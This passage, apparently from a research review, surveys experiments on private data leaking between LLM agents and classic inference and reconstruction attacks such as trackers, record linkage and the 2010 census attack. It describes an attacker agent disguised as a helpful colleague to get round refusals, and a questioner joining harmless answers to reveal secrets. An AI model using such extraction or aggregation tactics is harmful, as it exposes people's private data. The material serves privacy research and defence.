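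Between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had at least one unauthorised disclosure in some channel, regardless of how the agents were arranged or whether there was an attacker. Enlarging the system therefore changed who received the value much more than whether it leaked at all. If channels leaked independently, a ten-agent system should leak in many more scenarios than a two-agent one. The test itself may partly explain the stable rate, because a fixed program supplied the tool inputs and results in every arrangement, so leaks there were unlikely to vary much.

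On a third measure, the value reached at least one recipient outside the authorised set in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios. This is higher than the overall leak rate, even though any such delivery should also count towards that rate as an unauthorised disclosure. The two measures presumably apply different rules, so comparisons within one measure are safer than comparisons between them.

### What the 0% means

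The original pair must score 0% because it has no added agents for data to reach. It would score 0% even if the coordinator sent the worker every forbidden field in every run. The rise to 52.2% with seven agents therefore does not show that the pair kept the value safe.

With no attacker present, the added agents received a forbidden value in a third to a half of scenarios. The original agents could have withheld the value, so this is direct evidence that more data crosses the new channels than the task needs. However, two agents could already take on these tasks, so the extra agents may have had little to do. A designer who adds an agent for a specific job might give it narrower instructions.

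The share of scenarios in which an unauthorised agent received the value stayed at about 45% when the number of fully connected agents rose from four to ten. But this measure counts a scenario once, however many unauthorised agents received the value. If an agent broadcast the value to its whole group, the ten-agent system would have eight unauthorised recipients and the four-agent system two. The measure would treat these cases alike, though the difference would matter to an intruder who can break into only one agent.

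### The same arrangement with other models and software

Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the experiment with three more models. In every enlarged system, each model disclosed the value to added agents at least some of the time, but the four models' ranges did not overlap:

| Model | Lowest and highest rate across the enlarged systems |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57.1% to 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% to 49.9% |
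| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% to 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.3% to 11.5% |

The model mattered more than the arrangement. Only Qwen3-32B passed on clearly more data in the hierarchy than in the other enlarged systems; the other three models varied much less across them. Rates also differed by type of data, which the averages don't show. In the hierarchy, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest of the four, never passed an added agent a social security number, a phone number or a salary, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and a criminal history in 63.6%.

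Rerunning the experiment in a second framework, AutoGen, again produced disclosure to added agents in every enlarged system, at rates of 20.2% to 37.5%, but the arrangements ranked differently. The hierarchy had the highest rate in LangGraph, at 49.9%. In AutoGen its rate was 24.7%, well below the highest rate, which occurred in the fully connected groups.

To find out why, the researchers split the hierarchy runs by whether the value could reach an added agent in one step or needed another agent to relay it. In AutoGen, added agents received the value in 34.0% of the one-step runs but only 2.8% of the relay runs. In LangGraph the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%, so the extra distance gave no protection. AutoGen agents pass messages, so the value travels further only if each agent along the way repeats it. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram think this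 difference likely explains the results, but they haven't proven it, since the frameworks also differ in scheduling and other ways. If they are right, a diagram of who writes to whom can be misleading, because a shared state puts agents that look distant within one step of the data.

In a separate test, the same 485 scenarios ran on eight frameworks with the same model. Leak rates were at least 21% in AutoGen, LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, with AutoGen highest at 43.38%. They were below 0.7% in Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex, OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, with Google ADK lowest at 0.29%, though the differences among these four are too small to mean anything. Each framework coordinated agents in its own way, such as through handoffs or group chat, so the results may partly reflect differences in coordination.

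These percentages appear to be shares of recorded events, not of scenarios, so they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. The ranking also depends on the measure. AutoGen leaked nearly twice as often as LangGraph in this test, yet it delivered the value to added agents less often. A low leak rate may also result from agents garbling the data. LlamaIndex rarely leaked, but when its agents stated a checkable value, they got it right only 36% of the time, compared with 87% for AutoGen. But the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers counted only exact values, so garbling does not explain it.

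### When one agent goes looking

In those experiments, data mostly spread because agents volunteered it. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one agent tries to obtain another's private data. In their experiment, MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), one agent receives a synthetic private document, such as an adoption certificate with a name, a birth date and an identifier. All the agents then discuss a question they can answer without the document, such as what a unique identifier on an adoption certificate is for.

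The attacker's instructions describe it as a curious, helpful colleague who should collect all the required information. An openly hostile version of these instructions often made the model refuse. The agent with the document has instructions to be cooperative but cautious about sensitive information. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and writes a new one. The leak rate is the share of 104 private items that the attacker's final message reveals. Items that the attacker read but did not repeat do not count, so the rate understates how much reached the attacker. Liu and colleagues at first counted only exact matches. In the version published in July 2026, they also count items that a judge model can infer from the message.

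The experiment covers groups of four, five and six agents in six arrangements: the five above and a star whose workers also form a ring. Averaging the published rates over all the tested positions of attacker and target gives these results for six agents:

| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
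| Star with ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Chain | 12.9% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that denser connections raise leakage and that this broadly holds across models. The pattern is clear for Llama but weaker for the other models, and with GPT-4o-mini the tree leaked most. The fully connected group gives a rough idea of the noise. Every pair of agents in it is in the same position, so the three tested pairs should have had equal leakage rates. With DeepSeek, they ranged from 14.7% to 22.8%, a wider spread than the gap between that model's best and worst arrangements.

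The averages also depend on which positions the attacker and target hold. When Llama agents were arranged in a star, the leak rate was 30.8% when the coordinator was the target, 26.0% when it was the attacker, and 12.8% when both were workers. Two of these three tested pairings involve the coordinator, but a random choice of attacker and target would involve it only a third of the time. Weighting the rates to match a random choice lowers the star's average to 18.0%, slightly below the circle's 19.2%.

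Distance has a more consistent effect. In the six-agent chain, the average rates were:

| Steps from target to attacker | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

With Llama, each extra step roughly halved the leak rate, much as in the simple forwarding model above. The rate fell much more slowly with DeepSeek.

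Liu and colleagues plot leakage by round but give no table of rates. The curves rise steeply for two or three rounds and are flat by the third or fourth. The experiment's rules partly explain this timing. Questions and data both move one step per round, so an attacker next to its target can ask and get an answer in two rounds. From the far end of a six-agent chain, the same exchange takes ten rounds, which is the entire run. Most leaks come from attackers close to their targets, which have opportunities to get data early in the run.

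Larger groups leaked slightly less by the end, which Liu and colleagues attribute to agents checking one another. The distance between agents looks like a simpler explanation, at least for the circle. Llama's leak rate between neighbours was almost the same with four agents (30.1%) as with six (29.5%). But the average over all positions fell from 24.4% to 17.0%, mainly because an attacker in the larger circle can be three steps away, and at that distance it obtained only 6.1%.

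### What each experiment can show about adding an agent

MAMA always has one attacker, so every agent added to the group is harmless and can stand between the attacker and the target. The experiment measures how hard it is for the attacker to get the data, not how many agents end up with it. Its score ignores ordinary agents that learned the birth date along the way, while Ogundoyin and Ikram count them. Adding an agent to a chain can therefore both lower MAMA's leak rate and create one more recipient that shouldn't have the data.

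The two experiments' results for hierarchies also seem to conflict. Hierarchies had the highest rate in LangGraph, but MAMA's tree was among the safer arrangements for most models. MAMA's agents read only their neighbours' answers, so data travels further only if each agent along the way repeats it, as in AutoGen. Data could probably reach the LangGraph agents without being repeated at each step.

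Agents disclose protected data much more often when another agent asks for it. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted longer conversations with several kinds of turn. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, 25.9% of the turns disclosed the protected value, compared with 2.4% when an agent handed over a task. Adding one agent that asks many questions may therefore be a greater risk than adding several that ask none, even if the designer meant the questions to be helpful.

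In both experiments, some types of data leaked more easily than others. In MAMA, times and places leaked most, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked. The result for Gemini 3.7 Flash was similar. A test that tracks only identifiers will probably underestimate how much data agents pass on.

Long paths lose useful information as well. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted a marked identifier that the last agent needed and measured how far through the system it travelled. With GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, it travelled on average about 96% to 100% of the way in arrangements with direct links, 78% in trees and 50% where one agent merged reports from several others. Merging agents often dropped a detail that only one report contained. The tasks also differed between arrangements, which may explain some of the gap. A designer who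 lengthens paths to keep a diagnosis from spreading may also keep an allergy warning from reaching the last agent, which needs it.

All of these experiments vary the paths that sensitive data can take through a system where it is already available. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the data along with the work. In its 265 scenarios, several colleagues share an AI system, and either a single agent holds everyone's information or each person has an agent that holds only that person's. Nobody was attacking the system. The eight models tested included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026.

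On average, the single agent used 36.8% of the facts it should have left out of the task. The rate was 26.4% for separate agents that communicated through a coordinator and 19.0% for agents that wrote to each other directly. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, since adding a coordinator raised its rate from 49.5% to 57.9%. Another measure, how often data reached the wrong colleague, was 100% for the single agent because all the colleagues share that agent. This 100% and the 0% for two agents in the earlier experiment both result from how the measures are defined. They bias the comparisons equally strongly, the first towards splitting the task and the second towards keeping the system small.

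The divided systems protected privacy better but completed fewer tasks correctly. Fable 5.1's completion rate fell from 83.3% as a single agent to about 71% in either divided system, while Astra's fell from 76.3% to 33.7% with a coordinator and 41.9% without one. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the privacy gain to agents sharing less information overall, including information the task needed.

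Shared memory undid much of the gain. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and directly linked agents, data reached the wrong colleague at a rate of 14.9% to 28.0% without memory, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. When the agents also had private notes and a common store, the rate rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%. Every agent could read anything written to the common store.

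## Harmless fragments that reveal a secret together

In the experiments described so far, a leak means that a forbidden value, such as a salary or a diagnosis, reaches an agent or a log that should not have it. But an observer can also combine answers that are each harmless alone to learn a secret that no agent sent. This is called compositional leakage, and a filter that searches every message for forbidden values will miss it because no message contains one.

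Database researchers and statisticians showed decades ago, long before language models, how easily harmless fragments can combine to reveal a secret. They still disagree about how to tell a real disclosure from a lucky guess.

### Aggregation and inference

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who designed databases for classified information studied the aggregation problem, which arises when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A common example was an intelligence agency's phone book. One employee's number reveals almost nothing, but the full directory shows how many people work there and in which departments. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) describes a resource that is safe to release in small parts but risky to release in large ones.

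The inference problem is that someone can deduce a hidden item from visible ones, even when only a few are visible. Suppose the clinic's reporting tool refuses to give any count below five. A user asks how many patients over 60 have diabetes and gets 31, then asks the same question leaving out retired dentists and gets 30. If the clinic has only one retired dentist over 60, the user now knows that the dentist has diabetes. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that questions like these, which include a small group in a larger one, get around a minimum count in almost any statistical database.

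The two problems overlap. Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference* (1989) that many supposed aggregation problems were about a sensitive link between two items, such as a name and a salary. A designer can protect such a link by classifying it and storing it separately. That does not work for the phone book, where the sensitivity comes from the number of entries.

*Inference Aggregation Detection in Database Management Systems* (Thomas Hinke, 1988) proposes a way to search for unprotected links. The designer draws each type of data as a point and each known relationship as a line. If a secret line and a chain of public lines connect the same two points, a user may be able to deduce the secret by following the chain. The method finds only chains that the designer has drawn. In a 1995 survey of the field, Sushil Jajodia and Catherine Meadows pointed out that users also have outside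 knowledge, which no database can track.

The 2009 executive order *Classified National Security Information* lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That association must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it, so officials cannot classify a compilation just because it is large. Federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, still referred to this order in July 2026.

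The distinction matters for agents because the two problems need different defences. A cap on how many records one user can request would protect the phone book but not the dentist, because two answers were enough to reveal the secret.

### Joining records on shared details

The best-known case of joining fragments comes from Massachusetts in the 1990s. A state agency that bought health insurance for public employees gave researchers medical records without names or addresses, but with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20. It listed the same three details next to each voter's name. Six people on the roll shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in the governor's postcode, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record.

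Neither file alone linked a name to a diagnosis. The three details that appeared in both files made the link possible because few people have the same combination, although each detail is common. About 10,000 Americans share a typical birth date, and each sex makes up about half the population.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the combination becomes unique. Suppose a postcode has 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares a given person's combination is

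(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%.

In a postcode of 30,000 people, the chance falls to 60%. If the file gave only the year of birth, there would be 160 combinations, and about 62 people in the smaller postcode would share each one.

Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the three details were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%. Even by the lower figure, removing names protects only a minority of people. But a person who is unique in a file is not necessarily identified. Daniel Barth-Jones later pointed out that many Cambridge residents were not on the voter roll, so another man could have shared the governor's details. News reports of the governor's hospital stay made the match more certain than the join alone could.

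### Rebuilding records from totals

Sweeney's method needs a file of individual records. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that an attacker can rebuild such a file from totals, even inaccurate ones.

A hypothetical database stores one secret digit per patient, 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. Anyone can ask how many patients in a chosen group have a 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to E. An attacker asks about every possible group, then searches for a list of 0s and 1s whose counts are all within E of the answers.

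Any list that passes this test must be nearly correct. Suppose the list marks k patients as 1 whose true digit is 0. The true count for this group is 0, so the database's answer was at most E. The list's count for the group is k, which must be within E of that answer, so k is at most 2E. By the same reasoning, at most 2E patients are wrongly marked 0, so the list contains at most 4E mistakes. With 1,000 patients and answers that are wrong by up to 10, the attacker classifies at least 960 patients correctly.

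Nobody can ask about all 2^1,000 groups that can be drawn from 1,000 patients. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that an attacker needs to ask about only about n(log n)² randomly chosen groups to rebuild most of a database of n people, if the errors are well below √n (about 32 for 1,000 patients). A computer can then quickly find a list that fits the answers. The database's owner can prevent this only by giving fewer or less accurate answers. Checking each answer for harm does not help, because a count of several hundred patients always looks harmless.

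### The simulated attack on the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested this threat on its own publications. For the 2010 census it published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, many of them for census blocks, which can have a single resident. To protect unusual households, the bureau had swapped some of their records between locations. It then treated totals calculated from the swapped records as safe to publish.

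Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to recover those records using only 34 of the table sets. Most of the researchers worked at the bureau. The latest figures come from the version that the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2025.

A block in Yankton, South Dakota, is a simple example of the method. One table lists a single resident, who is White. Another shows that the resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. No single table contains the full description, but anyone with all three can put it together. For larger blocks, software searches for a set of records that would produce every published total.

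If ages are grouped into the bands used for blocks, only one set of records fits the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this without seeing any confidential data. In an earlier run with 32 of the 34 table sets, only 83 million people lived in such blocks. Adding two more sets of ordinary-looking totals removed the remaining uncertainty for another 14 million.

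Nationwide, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched real census responses when ages were grouped, but only 46.6% did when the exact age had to match.

Abowd and colleagues then attached names to the rebuilt records, much as Sweeney had, by matching them to an outside file on block, sex and age. They could then read off each person's race and ethnicity. They ran the attack with two outside files. One contained commercial data from around 2010, which was often wrong about where people lived. The other was an idealised file that took each person's block, sex and age directly from the census responses.

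### What guessing alone achieves

Critics of the bureau objected that much of this success required no attack. Many blocks are racially uniform, so a person's address is often enough to guess their race. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that some matches could occur by chance. Ruggles calls the exercise "pointless" unless the rebuilt records identify people better than random matching does. Paul Francis, in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicted the majority race of each block and called this a "non-attack", because the census exists to support such inferences.

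Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, add that the bureau's way of confirming a match is circular. If a block has ten women aged 22 to 24, all White and not Hispanic, the bureau's method can assign the ten names to the ten records in any order and still count ten confirmed identifications, so the count shows only that the women are alike.

The latest figures support the critics when everyone is included. The table shows how often each method was right when it named a person's race and ethnicity. A person is most exposed when their race and ethnicity is not the most common in their block, no one else there shares their sex and age group, and only one set of records fits the block.

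| Method | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, idealised file | Most exposed, commercial file | Most exposed, idealised file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's commonest group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's groups | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

With the commercial file, the attack did worse than guessing the most common group, and with the idealised file it did only 1.3 points better. A figure such as 208.5 million confirmed identifications is therefore a poor measure of how much the tables disclosed.

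Abowd and colleagues reply that the comparison should be with what someone could infer if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are White, so a guess about one resident's race is likely to be right whether or not she took part, and her answer adds almost nothing. For the only Asian resident of an otherwise White block, a guess based on the neighbours is wrong, and the tables can reveal that person's race only because they include their response.

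This reply works well for the most exposed people. Each of them is the only person of that sex and age group in the block, so the attacker cannot shuffle the names, and the circularity objection is no longer convincing. The gap between 95% and 20% is far too large to be due to chance.

However, the group is small, with 3.4 million people in the idealised test. The attack made a prediction for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million, which is 68% of the group and less than 1% of the people in the test. With the commercial file, it was correct for 560,000 people. Both sides can therefore be correct, because the tables disclosed a great deal about people who stood out but little about the average American beyond what a neighbour could guess.

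Two other objections are weaker. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. That cannot be true of the 70% of blocks with a single solution, though it is a fair point about exact ages. Muralidhar and Ruggles also show that simple arithmetic can rebuild the records of over 90% of the population by sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and conclude that better technology had not created a new danger. But more people can carry out an attack that needs only subtraction. Their stronger point is that nobody has documented a real identification from these tables, although a successful attacker would have little reason to publish one.

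For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added random noise under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what one person's data can reveal. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new method to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the most exposed people fell to about 22%, close to guessing. Swapping half of all households still left accuracy at 76% to 78%.

A government order of June 2026 bans the bureau from using such noise, Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, protests the order in *An American privacy emergency* and predicts less useful or fewer statistics, weaker protection, or both. Bureau officials have conceded that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization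 and Data Loss*. This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's result, since a data owner who may not blur the answers can still protect the data by giving fewer of them.

The census results also show why an average leak rate can mislead the designer of an agent system. Fragments about a patient with a rare illness may fit only that patient, even if the same kinds of fragments might fit hundreds of people when the illness is common.

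### Tables divided among agents

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether language models notice when someone is collecting fragments. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table and a questioner agent can query them all, one at a time. The scenarios include harmful combinations, which reveal something private, and harmless ones, which serve a legitimate purpose such as spotting a duplicate insurance claim. Both kinds require answers from several agents.

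In the example that opens their paper, one agent knows which customer number belongs to which name. A second knows what each customer number has bought, and a third holds insurance claims. A questioner could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the purchasing agent which customers bought both a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. The answer is a customer number.
2. Ask the agent with the names who has that number. The answer is John.
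3. Ask the insurance agent whether John has claimed for a heart condition. The answer is no.

The questioner can now infer that John is worried about a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed. None of the agents held that information, and each answer was unremarkable by itself. Even the insurance agent's "no" contributed, because it suggests that John is monitoring himself without a diagnosis. The conclusion is only probable, since John may have bought the equipment for a parent, but an insurer or employer could still act on it.

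In the older terminology, this is an inference problem. The link between John and his health worry is secret, but a series of permitted links, connected by the customer number, leads from one to the other. In the clinic example, the workers that fetch their own fields would use a record number in the same way. Anyone who can question all three could use that number to join the eight fields they hold.

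Patil and colleagues compared six ways for the agents to decide whether to answer:

- **Plain reasoning.** The agent thinks step by step but knows only its own table.
- **Reasoning with a list.** The agent also knows which combinations of data are sensitive.
- **Reasoning with a list and history.** The agent also sees earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind.** The agent uses the list and history to estimate what the questioner already knows and wants, and refuses if the questioner seems to be assembling a sensitive combination.
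- **Self-voting.** One agent makes the decision several times and refuses if any of its votes is to block.
- **Pooled voting.** The agents share their histories with the questioner and vote, and a single vote to block is enough.

The questioner was always Qwen3-32B. The agents holding the tables ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, all released in 2025. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful combinations blocked, then the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

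| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Reasoning with a list and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Pooled voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

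### Why a score of 50 means no discrimination

Patil and colleagues summarise each row with a balanced score, the average of the two percentages. With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 50.0%, which means that the agents did not separate harmful combinations from harmless ones at all.

To see why, let s be the percentage of harmless combinations that get through and h the percentage of harmful ones that do. The percentage blocked is 100 − h, so the balanced score is

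(100 − h + s) / 2 = 50 + (s − h) / 2.

The score rises above 50 only if harmless combinations get through more often than harmful ones. For Qwen3-32B, 68.9% of each kind got through, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.9% of each did, so both scored 50. An agent that answered everything or refused everything would also score 50.

The agents may not have been refusing. A harmful combination counts as blocked whenever the questioner fails to reach the secret, for any reason. Under plain reasoning, the agents had access to neither the sensitive combinations nor the earlier questions, so they had little basis for refusing. With Qwen3-32B, 31.1% of harmful attempts failed, and so did 31.1% of harmless ones. Ordinary mistakes, such as a garbled lookup, could explain both failure rates.

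Without the list and the history, GPT-5 blocked 70.5% of harmful combinations, presumably because some questions looked suspicious by themselves, and let through 63.6% of harmless ones. With both, it blocked 92.1% of harmful combinations and still let through 64.0% of harmless ones. Its balanced score of 78.0% was as good as with any of the more elaborate defences. The list and the history helped the other two models little or not at all.

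Some of the improvement from voting may come from telling the agents that they can refuse. The instructions for pooled voting offer an explicit choice to block. As printed in the paper, the instructions for reasoning with a list and history only let the agent answer or pass a question to another agent.

Patil and colleagues favour pooled voting as the best compromise between privacy and usefulness. It had the highest balanced score with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 79.8%, but self-voting scored slightly higher with Qwen3-32B, at 78.7% against 78.4%. With 119 scenarios, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about nine points in either direction, so these small differences do not show which method is better. Pooled voting also gathers the agents' histories in one shared place, which gives an intruder a new target.

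All the stronger defences were imperfect. On the strictest measure, a defence succeeds only if it blocks the harmful combination in a scenario and allows the matching harmless one. The best result was 61.8%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with pooled voting. With plain reasoning, the same model scored 20.5%.

### How far the experiment supports the case against splitting

Patil and colleagues gave the questioner in these tests a correct plan, which specified which agents to ask, for what and in which order. They wanted to measure how much the agents would reveal to somebody who already knew how the pieces fit together. A real intruder would have to work that out, so the rates at which the questioner obtained secrets are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for these models.

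The defenders also had an advantage, because in every defence except plain reasoning they knew in advance which combinations were dangerous. A clinic could write a rule against combining names, purchases and insurance claims, but it would have to think of that combination first. Jajodia and Meadows' worry about outside knowledge also applies here. If the questioner already knows John's customer number from a receipt, it needs one fewer answer from the agents, and they cannot see that.

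The data were also artificial. The researchers constructed every scenario so that no single table revealed the secret and the questioner had to join several, so the results cannot show how often such combinations occur in a real company's records. Qwen3-32B both played the questioner and judged whether the questioner had succeeded.

No test used a single agent holding all the tables, which is the most important gap in the evidence on whether to split a task. Such an agent might do worse, because one careless answer could reveal the whole secret, or better, because it would see every question and could recognise that together they would reveal the secret. Gupta and colleagues found that a single agent used more surplus facts than divided agents did, but their comparison does not settle this because it did not measure secrets that emerge only when answers are joined.

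The experiment by Patil and colleagues therefore shows that checking each answer locally can fail. It does not show that splitting data among agents is worse than keeping it together. An agent that has only its own table cannot check whether its answer completes a set that reveals a secret. Splitting the data creates this problem, but it also lets the designer decide whether any one user can question all the agents, a choice that a single agent does not offer. If John's insurer can reach only the insurance agent, it learns that John has made no claim for a heart condition, which it already knew.

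## Privacy guarantees that add up and those that fail when combined

An agent that cannot see the other agents' answers could still answer safely if it limited how much each of its own answers reveals and some rule turned the separate limits into a limit for the whole system. Differential privacy provides such rules, but k-anonymity, an older way of protecting published records, does not, and combining two k-anonymous files can reveal information that each file hides on its own.

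### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy describes a procedure rather than its output. The procedure has a random element, usually noise on top of a true figure, and every result must be nearly as likely with one person's real data as with different data in their place. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

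Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. An ε of 0.5 allows the probability to change by a factor of up to 1.65, and an ε of 5 allows a factor of up to 148.

Suppose an insurer thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having diabetes, then sees a result that the clinic computed from many records, including hers. Her record can raise the insurer's estimate to at most 15% if ε is 0.5, and to at most 94% if ε is 5.

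The insurer may still learn about her from other people's data, for example if the result shows that most patients her age have diabetes. As McSherry (2010) explains in *Privacy Integrated Queries*, differential privacy promises only that if something bad happens to a participant, taking part will not be the cause. The Census Bureau's researchers took the same view when they disregarded guesses that a neighbour could make anyway.

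McSherry's paper describes PINQ, a system that lets analysts query a database without seeing its records. When an analyst asks for a count, PINQ adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.5, the answer is off by two patients on average, and by more than ten in fewer than 1% of cases. This noise would weaken the attack on the retired dentist, which relied on a difference of exactly one patient between two counts.

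### Why the losses add

Suppose two agents each publish a result that depends on the same patient, with limits ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of seeing both results is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second, given the first. Changing the patient's record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁. With the first result held fixed, it changes the other by at most e^ε₂. The pair can therefore change by at most

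e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Under this rule, called basic composition, privacy losses on the same person's data add up. Smith's lecture notes *Advanced Composition* (2025) point out that the argument needs no assumption about how the second question was chosen. The losses still add if an agent reads the first result before deciding what to ask next, because the comparison always holds the earlier results fixed.

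The rule also holds when the agents use different databases. In *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan prove it for an adversary who picks a new database and a new procedure at every step after seeing all the earlier results. Their motivating case is a person whose data many organisations use over a lifetime, but the proof also covers a team of agents.

If ten agents each publish a result with an ε of 0.5 about the same patients, an auditor who checks the results one at a time finds that each has a limit of 0.5, or a factor of 1.65. For an observer who reads all ten, the limit is an ε of 5, or a factor of 148. For example, if all ten agents publish the same count with fresh noise, the observer can average the counts, which shrinks the typical error by a factor of about three.

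If the ten agents instead pass around one noisy count, the observer learns nothing more from the extra copies. Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the original privacy limit, as long as the computation doesn't use the raw data again. Epsilon therefore measures something different from the number of field copies in the clinic example. Total epsilon rises when a second agent goes back to the records and counts again, but not when the same noisy count is forwarded to twenty agents.

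A designer can also limit the total privacy loss and divide it among the agents, so that splitting the work reduces accuracy instead of privacy. To keep ten agents within 0.5 overall, the clinic would allow each of them 0.05, and the average error of each count would rise from two patients to twenty.

### A smaller total for many small steps

The plain sum covers the worst case, in which every result shifts the odds as far as possible in the same direction. In practice, noise makes some results point towards the truth and others away from it.

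Smith illustrates this with randomised response, in which a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and falsely otherwise. At an ε of 0.1, the answer is true 52.5% of the time. A true answer shifts the odds towards the truth by a factor of e^ε, and a false one shifts them away by the same factor, so the average privacy loss is only 0.005 per answer. Over 100 answers about the same fact, the average total loss is 0.5, whereas adding up the ε values gives 10.

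An average is not a guarantee, because an unlucky person may have more true answers than usual. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow for a small failure probability δ. For k steps that each lose at most ε, they prove a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

In this bound, called advanced composition, the square-root term covers unlucky runs and the other term covers the average loss. A tighter version in Smith's notes replaces e^ε − 1 with (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). In the table, δ is one in a million.

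| Steps | Plain sum | Dwork and colleagues | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 steps at 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 steps at 0.5 | 5 | 11.6 | 9.5 |

For ten steps that each lose 0.5, both advanced formulas give a larger total than adding the losses. All of these limits are valid, so a designer can use whichever is smallest. With the formula of Dwork and colleagues, the advanced total is smaller than the plain sum only if there are at least 35 steps at 0.1 each, or at least 224 at 0.5 each. If each step loses 0.7 or more, it is never smaller. Advanced composition therefore doesn't help a system with a handful of agents that each publish one result, but it can help an agent that sends hundreds of very noisy queries.

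Even where it helps, the total may be too large to offer much protection. A limit of 6.3 still allows a factor of about 550, although that is far better than the 22,000 that a limit of 10 allows.

A procedure that meets the relaxed definition with its own failure probability δ can fail completely, whereas in the examples above the loss can never exceed the plain sum, however unlucky the patient. Smith's example is an algorithm called "name and shame", which publishes each person's raw data with probability δ. With a million patients and a δ of one in a million, it exposes one patient's full record on average.

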